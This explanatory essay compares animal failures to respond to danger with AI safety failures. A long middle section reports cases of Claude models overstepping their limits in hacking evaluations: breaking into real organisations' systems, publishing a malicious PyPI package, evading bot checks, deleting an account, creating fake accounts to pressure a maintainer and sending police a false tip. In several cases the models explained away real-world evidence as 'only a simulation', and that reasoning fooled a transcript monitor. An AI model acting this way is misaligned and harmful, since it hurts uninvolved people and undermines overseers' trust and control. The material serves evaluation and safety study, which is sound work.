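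*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that when a model fails to refuse a harmful request in a little-used language, it still represents the request as harmful, but the representation does not lead to a refusal. Naive prey, by contrast, fail to recognise a new predator as a threat. If so, the language gap counts as a failure of response, and making harmful requests easier for the model to recognise would be the wrong remedy.

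Harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals, much as island life weakened the quolls' fear. Companies often train a finished model further on their own examples to suit a particular job. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 with ordinary instructions and answers, including the Alpaca set. The share of dangerous requests that received harmful answers rose from under 1% to about 16% in Llama 2, and from about 5% to over 30% in GPT-3.5.

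Refusals can erode because they depend on some of the same weights as ordinary answers, and because every new example rewards the model for complying. Disuse alone explains the loss poorly, since a model saves no energy by losing an unused refusal, and training changes its weights only where that helps with the new examples. The reward for complying is closer to Jolly and Phillips's account of the quolls, in which competition actively favoured boldness, than to relaxed selection. But the change happens differently in the two cases. The island's quoll population could become fearless without any animal losing its own fear, because bold animals could leave more young, whereas further training alters the one model that already had the response.

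## Under-triggering: danger signs noticed and explained away

An animal or model can also fail to respond to a danger sign that it perceives and could interpret correctly, because something else in the situation prevents the response. Context can make danger seem unlikely, or make responding seem to require giving up too much. Either judgement can be right, since a deer beside a busy footpath would have too little time to eat if it fled from every hiker.

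Context should still give way to evidence. If the signs of danger are independent of one another, the odds of danger after seeing them are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n$$

where $p$ is the initial probability of danger and each $L$ is the likelihood ratio of one sign. Suppose an animal starts out believing that danger is present once in 1,000 cases. Ten signs, each twice as likely in danger as in safety, bring it to about even odds. A strong initial belief can therefore justify ignoring the first few signs, but not dozens of them, unless the signs are really one sign repeated.

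### Tame animals and hungry ones

Habituation, the weakening of a response through repeated harmless exposure, could endanger animals if losing their fear of people also made them less wary of predators. Geffroy, Samia and colleagues (2015) proposed this in *How Nature-Based Tourism Might Increase Prey Vulnerability to Predators*. Visitors make prey bolder, both by habituating them and by scaring off many of their predators. If the boldness persists when the visitors leave, or when predators get used to people too, the prey could be easier to catch.

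Some animals seem to treat people as a sign of safety. Nowak and colleagues reported in 2014 that samango monkeys in South Africa took more food from feeding stations near the ground, where the monkeys are most exposed, when researchers were following them. The monkeys may well have been safer then, since predators often avoid people.

The weakest part of the proposal is the claim that habituation to people spreads to predators. Habituation is usually specific to the repeated cue, so an animal that ignores hikers may still flee from a hawk. Geffroy, Sadoul and colleagues (2020) later pooled 173 studies of 102 species and found that defences against predators weaken in domesticated and urban animals. But many studies of urban animals measure how close a person can get, which doesn't show how the animals would respond to a predator. Vincze and colleagues (2019) studied great tits' responses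 to both humans and sparrowhawks, and found that urban birds took greater risks than forest birds with each. Habituation spreading from people to hawks would produce that result, but so would bolder birds settling in towns, or hawks being less of a threat there. The spread is plausible, but it is much less certain that it kills many animals.

Hunger weakens an animal's response to danger because responding means missing food. Young coho salmon dart out to catch drifting insects, and Dill and Fraser showed in 1984 that they make shorter trips after seeing a model predator. Hungry fish shortened their trips less. They may have judged the danger just as well as the other fish but accepted more of it, which can be the right choice under state-dependent detection theory for an animal running out of reserves.

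### Four break-ins during security tests

The best-documented cases in AI come from Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and reassessed the first three.

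An outside firm, Irregular, built all four exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. The incidents occurred in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models ran without the cybersecurity classifiers that accompany Anthropic's released models. Anthropic tested those classifiers on three of the incidents and found that they would have stopped all three.

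The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait for the target to install it. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all run by security companies that scan new uploads. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the live database of the company running it.

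Mythos 5 noticed at one step that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. According to the July account, it concluded this because it did not recognise the (genuine) certificate authorities securing its connections and because the systems gave the year as 2026. The second reason would be a product of distribution shift if the model's training text came mostly from earlier years, making the true date look staged.

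An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its assigned target when that machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then scanned neighbouring addresses, assumed they were other contestants' targets and broke into one. It stopped much later, when it recognised the name of a real company.

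A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was part of the exercise. It never claimed that the company was simulated. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account.

In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. It referred to such systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its recorded passages of reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%.

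### How Anthropic revised its account

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. The models had been misinformed, and such exercises normally include realistic details, so a realistic target didn't clearly prove that anything was wrong. The company was also somewhat optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

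By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' biased reasoning and their recklessness in pursuing the task had both contributed. Biased reasoning here means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

The optimism about the research model also looked premature. Anthropic restarted the model from where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped later, but nobody could have relied on that.

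Anthropic did not find that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. It used automated filters to search about 481 million more transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### Experiments on Mythos 5

To test whether Mythos 5 could have interpreted the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each tool output from the incident, such as a web page or a server's reply, on its own. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in three cases, about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the remaining 27% was real.

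The contrast is striking but slightly unfair, because the separate instances answered a direct question, while the model in the incident mentioned the matter only when it chose to. The separate instances also had not been told that there was no internet access, which would have been a legitimate reason for more doubt. The research model is a closer comparison because it was debating the question at the time. It labelled 31% of its evidence as real, while separate instances labelled 66% of the same evidence as real.

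Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% some 180 actions later and to nearly zero by the time it published the package. Signs of a real internet kept accumulating, so the share should have risen.

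Other results suggest that the model's answers depended on more than the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it went back to saying it was certain that nothing was real, and in only 7% did it stop or reduce its actions. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when challenged, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

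In a second set of experiments, researchers added details such as genuine-looking certificate information to the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, then let it continue. The share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time, as often as without the added evidence. Adding the evidence earlier, when the model was only exploring, made no clear difference either.

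The 88% figure is weaker evidence of concern than it seems. When asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model said yes in 17% of the continuations with added evidence and 10% of those without, and the margins of error overlapped. The model was apparently much more willing to mention that a server looked real than to accept that someone could be hurt.

However, the model never went on to publish the package by its original route when a line in the output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of these continuations, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

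Other AI models graded most of these results, and Anthropic's staff could not check every judgement by hand. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. The continuations also began partway through a transcript that already contained questionable actions, which may have made further questionable actions more likely.

### The pull of the model's own activity

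Those earlier actions may be part of the explanation. Anthropic inserted a message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task, and varied how many turns the model took between reading the message and reaching the harmful step.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. Three turns are very few in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. A warning usually keeps more than half its effect on a person who reads it and then spends a minute on something else.

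A separate incident supports the finding. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted a malicious change to a volunteer's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

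Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. Long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the system periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it continued in three of 25 samples.

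This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence closed off the original route. Much of the difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic's sentence was in the output immediately before the model's next move, whereas the AISI edits were in a summary of past work from which the model could continue for up to 50 turns.

### Other models and other tests

Six of the seven models in the AISI experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued an attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did resembles the one between refusing in chat and then making a forbidden tool call. But it depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Claude models.

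Both organisations also built simulated exercises to see how often models would attack outsiders. In Anthropic's exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and Anthropic measured whether the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving someone. AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic also scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in another set of scenarios.

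| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Malicious delivery (AISI) | Mean biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% | about 4.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% | about 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% | about 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% | about 1.6 |

Mythos 5 did worst on both behavioural tests, but the two newer models look far safer on the AISI test than on Anthropic's. The tests use different measures, and Anthropic's automated tester tried to draw out bad behaviour, so neither set of rates is a good guide to how often the models behave badly in normal use.

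The improvement in the newer models is also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's exercise, they took severely harmful actions only when they described the environment as simulated, which it was. In the AISI exercise, newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, which raised the possibility in 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

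OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its behaviour may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do on a real network.

The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises, though the evidence there is thinner. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing fees or access tokens to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and reports minimal impact.

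In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the model's instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but did not rule out submitting forms. The model may have had no warning sign to dismiss, because nothing in the published account indicates that it noticed a danger and explained it away.

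Outside scrutiny of the four break-ins has been limited. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate them with access to transcripts and staff, but the review it published in October is not about the break-ins. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal risk report for August, and Anthropic could veto its publication. The AISI study is a better check on Anthropic's conclusions, although it concerns a different incident and AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings as they worked.

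### Where the bias may come from

Much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments, such as imitation websites, where "this is only a simulation" is nearly always true. Anthropic suggests that models may therefore lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. In terms of the threshold rule, training would have taught them that their actions are very unlikely to hurt anyone, and they would keep using that estimate in environments where it is wrong.

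Anthropic found traces of this in Mythos 5's training. In one episode, the model needed to buy a ticket but had no credit card, so it used a colleague's. It noted that this might be financial misuse, but went ahead because it was in a sandbox. In the families of computer-use tasks where such behavior occurred, the share of episodes with reckless or dishonest acts excused as simulated fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. The decline suggests that training was not rewarding the habit overall, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

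The company reduced biased reasoning with exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through training, when its mean biased-reasoning score was about 5.2, and continued training it with a broader set of these alignment exercises. Its score fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

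Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises but released one without them. It worried that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the released version much more usable. The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

A better score may not be enough to prevent harmful actions. Opus 4.6's mean score, above 4.7, was worse than Mythos 5's, yet Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in only 21% of runs of Anthropic's exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Something besides biased reasoning must have made Mythos 5 so much more likely to take such actions.

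### False belief, motivated reasoning or the pull of the task

The simplest reading is that the models sincerely believed what they wrote. For Mythos 5, this fits the effect of the plain statement that a host was live. The warning signs are also weaker evidence against this reading than their number suggests. A good replica of the internet would produce most of them too, so each is little evidence that the environment was real, and many point to the same fact. But sincere belief does not explain why the model's estimate of the risk fell when someone merely questioned it, or why it admitted more in private.

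Those results fit motivated reasoning better. In a sound alarm system, the estimated probability of danger doesn't depend on the consequences of responding. In motivated reasoning, danger seems less likely because stopping would mean failing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models made about the maintainer. One was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas confusion alone should have produced at least some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is a poor explanation.

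On the third reading, the model recognises the danger but the task outweighs it, as food does for a hungry salmon. This would explain why Mythos 5 kept acting after saying that its target might be real. The research model's behaviour also supports this reading. When Anthropic told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Opus 4.6 had tried to give up before it attacked anyone, so having no way to stop seems to have mattered a great deal for both models.

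The second and third readings probably both apply to Mythos 5, but it is unclear whether the model internally represented its targets as real. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into written explanations. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the explanations indicated that they were real. However, these explanations can contain invented details. One also described an answer as "building a justification for continuing", which may only have summarised the answer's text. Anthropic regards these results as weak evidence.

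Even an insincere explanation can disable other safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only Mythos 5's actions and their results, without its reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

Opus 4.7 needs a different explanation, because it had recognized that its target was real. Its mistake was about permission. When asked whether it had permission to attack, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted that permission, it always answered that nobody had. A record showing that the company was years old barely changed how often it interfered with the real site (67%, compared with 69% without the record). But a notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, nearly all of it reading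 without changing anything, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero.

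## Cues stronger than any in the original environment

An oystercatcher may neglect its own eggs to sit on a gull's egg twice their size. The gull's egg is a supernormal stimulus because it draws a stronger response than the natural cue. A stronger response can mean that the animal chooses the supernormal stimulus over the natural cue, as the oystercatcher does, or that it responds more vigorously. A street lamp is supernormal to turtle hatchlings only in the first sense, because it changes their direction but hardly affects how vigorously they crawl.

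Ordinary over-triggering is a protective response to something harmless, and it can be weaker than the response to real danger. For example, when Claude Fable 5's classifier blocked the question "What are mitochondria", the cue was faint and the threshold was very low. A supernormal danger cue would have to produce a stronger response than real danger does.

### Why a response can keep rising

In the worked example with two bell-shaped curves, a stronger cue always meant more danger, even far beyond the range that selection could test. But that result depends on the shape of the curves out there. Suppose dangerous cues still average 2 but vary half as much, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The likelihood ratio becomes

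$$2\,e^{x^2/2 \,-\, 2(x-2)^2}$$

This ratio is about 15 at a strength of 2 but drops below 1 at about 4.2. At 6, the cue favours safety by roughly 600,000 to one, because a freak harmless event is much more likely than a predator to produce it. An animal that treated every stronger cue as more dangerous would be badly wrong at 6. But only one or two encounters in 100,000 produce a cue above 4.2, so the mistake would rarely matter, and the rule could last until someone made an artificial cue of strength 6.

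Nervous systems may also acquire such rules easily. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* represents each stimulus as a pattern of activation in the sense organs, and measures how similar two stimuli are by how much their patterns overlap. A simple version of this measure is

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is how strongly the new stimulus activates receptor $i$ and $w_i$ is how strongly the familiar one does. A brighter or louder version of the familiar stimulus raises every $x_i$, so it overlaps with the familiar pattern even more than the familiar stimulus itself does. A change of colour mostly shifts activation from some receptors to others, which usually reduces the overlap.

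Experiments show much the same difference. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed how animals respond to stimuli that differ from familiar ones. The response often keeps rising as a stimulus becomes more intense than the familiar one, but it peaks close to the familiar stimulus when a change only rearranges the same amount of stimulation. They found these patterns in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, for both learned and inherited responses.

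Some preferences for unnatural cues probably have another origin. Females of several fish species prefer red mates even where the males are not red, perhaps because red also indicates nutritious food. Robertson argues in *A Cognitive Perspective on Evolutionary Traps* that hidden preferences can cause a trap even when the new signal does not mimic any cue the animal evolved to use.

### Peak shift

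Learning can produce a preference for exaggerated cues too. Suppose an animal learns that a shadow 5 cm wide means a predator and that a shadow 4 cm wide means nothing. Each lesson spreads to similar sizes. The first increases the tendency to flee and the second reduces it, so the net tendency at size $x$ might be

$$100\,e^{-(x-5)^2/8} - 80\,e^{-(x-4)^2/8}$$

| Width of shadow (cm) | Raised by the predator lesson | Lowered by the harmless lesson | Net tendency to flee |
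|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.7 | 70.6 | −9.9 |
| 4 | 88.2 | 80.0 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 29.4 |
| 6 | 88.2 | 48.5 | 39.7 |
| 7 | 60.7 | 26.0 | 34.7 |

The animal flees most readily from a shadow of about 6 cm, which it has never seen. Psychologists call this peak shift. It happens because a 6 cm shadow is only slightly less like the predator's than a 5 cm shadow is, but much less like the harmless one. The net tendency to flee falls for larger shadows and is down to 10 at 9 cm.

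Pigeons show a shift of this kind, called peak shift. In an experiment summarised in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, birds learned to tell two colours apart by pecking at a lit key. When the researchers then tried other colours, every bird pecked most at one on the side of the positive training colour away from the negative one. In one group, peak rates were 33% to 80% higher than for the training colours. Ghirlanda and Enquist see no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation.

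### Gull chicks and beer bottles

A hungry gull chick pecks at its parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported showing newly hatched herring gull chicks a series of slightly altered model heads. The strongest stimulus they found was a long, thin red rod that had three white rings near the tip and looked nothing like a head.

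In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) tested the rod on a closely related species, using chicks that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. The table gives the average number of pecks in 30 seconds.

| Other models in the trial | Chicks | Red rod | Ordinary model head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head seen from below | 31 | 21.7 | 17.1 |
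| Heads with one feature of the rod | 22 | 20.9 | 10.4 |
| Heads with three features of the rod | 22 | 22.0 | 20.1 |

The chicks pecked at the rod about the same number of times in each trial, but they pecked at the ordinary head twice as often in the third trial as in the second. The rod's advantage therefore ranged from 9% to 100%, and the 9% difference was not statistically significant. Ross-Smith suggests that the other models in the third trial were attractive enough to make the chicks peck more at everything.

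The white stripes contributed most. Adding them to an ordinary head raised the pecking rate from 10.4 to 17.1, while making the bill longer or thinner had practically no effect. Chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 mm wide and less at thinner or thicker ones, so exaggerating a feature didn't always increase pecking.

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because a chick crouching under its parent sees the bill from below, where it looks long and thin. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked no more at a model of this view than at a head in profile, which counts against the idea. The rod may instead look like a worm. In a 1981 experiment by other researchers, chicks called to model heads but were nearly silent in front of rods, as if they took the rods for food. If so, this famous supernormal stimulus might not be an exaggerated bill. Ross-Smith found some support for the food explanation but could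 not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

Textbooks cite a related experiment by Tinbergen as showing that chicks prefer a red patch on a yellow bill to patches of other colours. Machteld (2013) recounts that Tinbergen left his original data sheets and models at Leiden University. The data showed more pecks at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. In later accounts, he described an experiment he had never carried out, in which he showed each model equally often.

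Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the models. Red came first when they showed all the colours equally often, but not when they showed red more often, because the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately. Tinbergen's guess was about right, although his published evidence did not support it. Neither version tested the striped rod.

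The beetle example rests on much less evidence. In Australia, males of the species *Julodimorpha bakewelli* try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose gleaming surface resembles a female's. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) describes how the biologists Gwynne and Rentz, who published the case in 1983, set four bottles on open ground. Two bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted bottles in all. They stayed until the researchers removed them, and another male, found elsewhere, held on while ants bit its genitals. The response was strong and persistent, but the test included no live females, so it did not measure whether males prefer bottles to them.

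Most of the classic cases concern food, mates or young. *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps* (Zimmer, 2013) describes Robertson, Rehage and Sih's survey of 445 studies. In 86% of the severe traps, the harmful option was more attractive than its natural counterpart. Such a survey provides little evidence about exaggerated fear, because researchers look for traps where animals approach something harmful.

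Fear may also leave less room for a supernormal response. If an animal has a low threshold for fleeing and already flees from an ordinary predator as fast as it can, an exaggerated one cannot make it flee faster.

### Artificial eyes that approach

The best candidates for a supernormal danger cue come from attempts to keep birds away from aircraft and fishing nets. Many animals avoid staring eyes, and most flee from anything that grows rapidly in their view, as an object about to hit them does. In *Wide-eyed glare scares raptors*, Hausberger, Boigné and colleagues (2018) combined the two cues in a pair of black circles on white that repeatedly expanded on a screen.

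They first tested 27 tame birds of prey from 13 species. Each bird sat a metre from the screen and saw ten displays for ten seconds each, in random order. These included the expanding eyes, expanding discs and spirals, still shapes and a plain grey screen. Only the expanding eyes produced significantly more reactions than chance, with 55% of the birds trying hard to fly away and another 33% turning their faces away.

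The team then placed two screens, each four metres square, beside the runway of Lourdes-Tarbes-Pyrénées airport in France. The screens stayed off for about two weeks, then showed the eyes all day for about five weeks. In the first week of display, the number of birds of prey in the open area in front of the screens fell by a factor of 2.8 from the week before, to 0.8 per count. Their numbers tripled where obstacles hid the screens. The number of crows and magpies fell by a factor of 6.9 where they could see the eyes. Hausberger and colleagues found no sign of habituation over the five weeks, though a few birds stayed on nearby poles with their backs to the screens.

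The effect was large, but the study covered one airport in one season. Mowing and harvesting on the surrounding farmland also changed where birds fed during the display period. Farming is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the results differed between places where the screens were visible and places where they were hidden. Still, a trial that switched the screens on and off repeatedly would have been more convincing.

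Results at sea were weaker. In *Buoys with looming eyes deter seaducks and could potentially reduce seabird bycatch*, Rouxel, Crawford and colleagues (2021) tested buoys with large eyes on one side and smaller eyes on the other, so that the eyes seemed to grow and shrink as the wind turned them. In an Estonian bay, these buoys reduced the number of long-tailed ducks within 50 metres by about 20–30% compared with ordinary flag buoys. The researchers swapped the two sites halfway through, so a difference between the sites is unlikely to explain the result. They report some habituation within 25 days, but their estimate was too uncertain to rule out no habituation at all.

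The buoys were meant to stop birds drowning in nets. *Looming-eyes buoys fail to reduce seabird bycatch in the Icelandic lumpfish fishery* (Rouxel, Arnardóttir and Oppel, 2023) compared 61 strings of nets with buoys to 875 without. At similar depths, the nets with buoys caught a median of 0.19 birds per string per day and the others 0.18. The margin of error on the difference was about 0.21 either way, which is larger than the catch, so the trial could have missed a useful reduction. The trial also provides almost no evidence about long-tailed ducks. The nets without buoys caught ten and the nets with buoys caught none, but at the same rate the nets with buoys would have been expected to catch fewer than one.

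Eye shape may not be the cue that matters. In *Evaluating Aversion to Eye-Like Stimuli as a Foraging Deterrent*, Kelley, Thompson and colleagues (2026) offered herring gulls in English coastal towns a choice of two takeaway boxes, one with toy eyes. Of the 32 gulls that pecked, only seven chose the box with eyes. Other gulls were shown a single box three times. Seven of the 15 given the box with eyes never pecked it, while most of the rest pecked it readily. In a third experiment, 13 gulls chose a box with eye-like circles and 23 chose one with squares of equal contrast. Kelley and colleagues conclude that contrast probably mattered more than resemblance to eyes. The difference was not significant, but its direction was consistent with greater fear of the circles, and 36 gulls are too few to settle whether eye shape matters.

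These studies show that artificial cues can set off false alarms, some lasting for weeks. None of them compared the artificial eyes with a real predator, so they do not show a supernormal response. An approaching eagle might have cleared the French runway of birds faster than the screens did. The toy eyes in the gull experiment were only 15 mm across, so they were not an exaggerated cue.

### Images built to excite a detector

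Researchers can search for a supernormal stimulus directly if they can measure a detector's response to any input they choose. In an artificial image network, a unit is a small part of the calculation that responds to some pattern, such as fur or a wheel. Starting from random noise, a program works out how each pixel affects the unit's response and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it:

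$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta \, \nabla_x f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the unit's response and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The network stays fixed. After many steps, the image can activate the unit more than any photograph in the training set. The image often contains dense repetitions of the pattern the unit detects.

Similar searches work on living brains. In 2019 Ponce and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of macaques while a program generated images, keeping and recombining those that made a neuron fire most. Many of the resulting images excited the neurons more than large collections of natural images did. In the same year Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an artificial network as a model of another visual area and designed images to push chosen groups of neurons beyond their usual range. On average, these images raised activity roughly 40% above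 the highest level their naturalistic images had produced.

These images are supernormal stimuli for a neuron, which is a weaker result than a supernormal stimulus for an animal, because nobody showed that the monkeys behaved differently towards them. Beer bottles also excited beetles by accident, whereas a program tries thousands of images to find the one that excites the neuron most. An optimised image can therefore reveal that a detector responds unusually strongly to some input without showing that such an input will ever occur in ordinary use.

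A confident mistake is not necessarily supernormal either. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images that look like static or abstract patterns to people, but a network labelled them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, and networks are often just as confident about real photographs. The labels were wrong, but these figures do not show that the network responded more strongly than usual.

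### Refusal and alarming words

A language model's refusal signal, $h \cdot d$, measures the overlap between its activations, $h$, and a direction, $d$, that points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. Animals may compare stimuli in a similar way. An input would produce a stronger signal than any harmful request in training if its activations lay further along $d$. As in peak shift, the strongest response could go to something that differs more from the harmless examples than the real dangers do.

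Whether ordinary text can produce such activations depends on how the model combines words. Most language models use attention, where each step takes a weighted average of information from the words before it, and the weights add up to one. Suppose an alarming word contributes 1 to this average, any other word contributes 0, and all the weights are equal. A 20-word request with two alarming words then averages 0.1, and one with ten averages 0.5. If every word is alarming, the average is 1, however long the text is. In this simple case, the signal grows with the density of alarming words but never exceeds the contribution of the most alarming word.

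A real model has many layers that combine these averages in more complicated ways, so its ceiling is less strict. Most models also rescale their activations to a standard size between layers, which limits how large the overlap with any direction can become. Even with both limits, a signal could still be stronger than those produced by ordinary harmful requests, which may be below the maximum.

There is little evidence on whether this happens. None of the refusal studies described so far varied the density of alarming words while keeping the requests equally harmless. When Xue and colleagues reworded their refusal triggers, refusals fell as the wording moved away from the training examples. That experiment weakened the cue, but a supernormal response would appear only when the cue is stronger than in training.

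The model they trained on refusals and general instructions refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. This is weak evidence of a supernormal response, because the two sets of prompts differ in many ways and both refusal rates were so close to 100% that a stronger signal could hardly raise them.

Gupta and colleagues came closer when they strengthened the refusal signal beyond its normal level, which suppressed even harmless tool calls in two models. But they changed the activations directly, so the experiment doesn't show that any text would have the same effect. Optimised strings can set off a safety classifier, but researchers who count only blocks can't tell how strongly the classifier responded, because it blocks a string whether the score is just above the threshold or far beyond it.

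A better test would measure the signal itself on three sets of text: plainly worded dangerous requests, harmless requests with a few alarming words, and harmless requests with many. If the signal were stronger for the third set than for the first, the model would have an internal supernormal response. Researchers could test whether this affected behaviour by measuring how much evidence of a harmless purpose it took to reverse a refusal. Alarming wording would be a supernormal cue in practice if harmless requests full of it required more evidence than plainly worded dangerous ones.

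## A correct alarm with the wrong response

In a response mismatch, an animal or an AI system detects danger correctly but responds with an action that no longer protects it. For example, a toad may freeze in front of a car. Keeping still hides the toad from predators that hunt by spotting movement, but it doesn't protect it from a car. This differs from over-triggering because the danger is real, and from under-triggering because the toad does respond.

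Nesse's inequality for defences compares the harm an animal suffers with and without the defence. On a road, freezing can increase the harm because the toad spends longer in the path of traffic. The bracketed difference in the inequality is then negative, so a toad that notices cars more reliably is worse off.

### Animals in front of vehicles

*Animal reactions to oncoming vehicles* (Lima, Blackwell and colleagues, 2015) divides an encounter with a vehicle into detection, threat assessment and evasion. The animal has to succeed at all three to avoid a collision. A detection failure corresponds to a missing cue, and an assessment failure often corresponds to a discounted one. For example, North Atlantic right whales did not react to approaching ships or to recordings of them, but reacted vigorously to recordings of whale alert calls. Evidently, they could respond to an alarm but did not treat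 ships as a threat.

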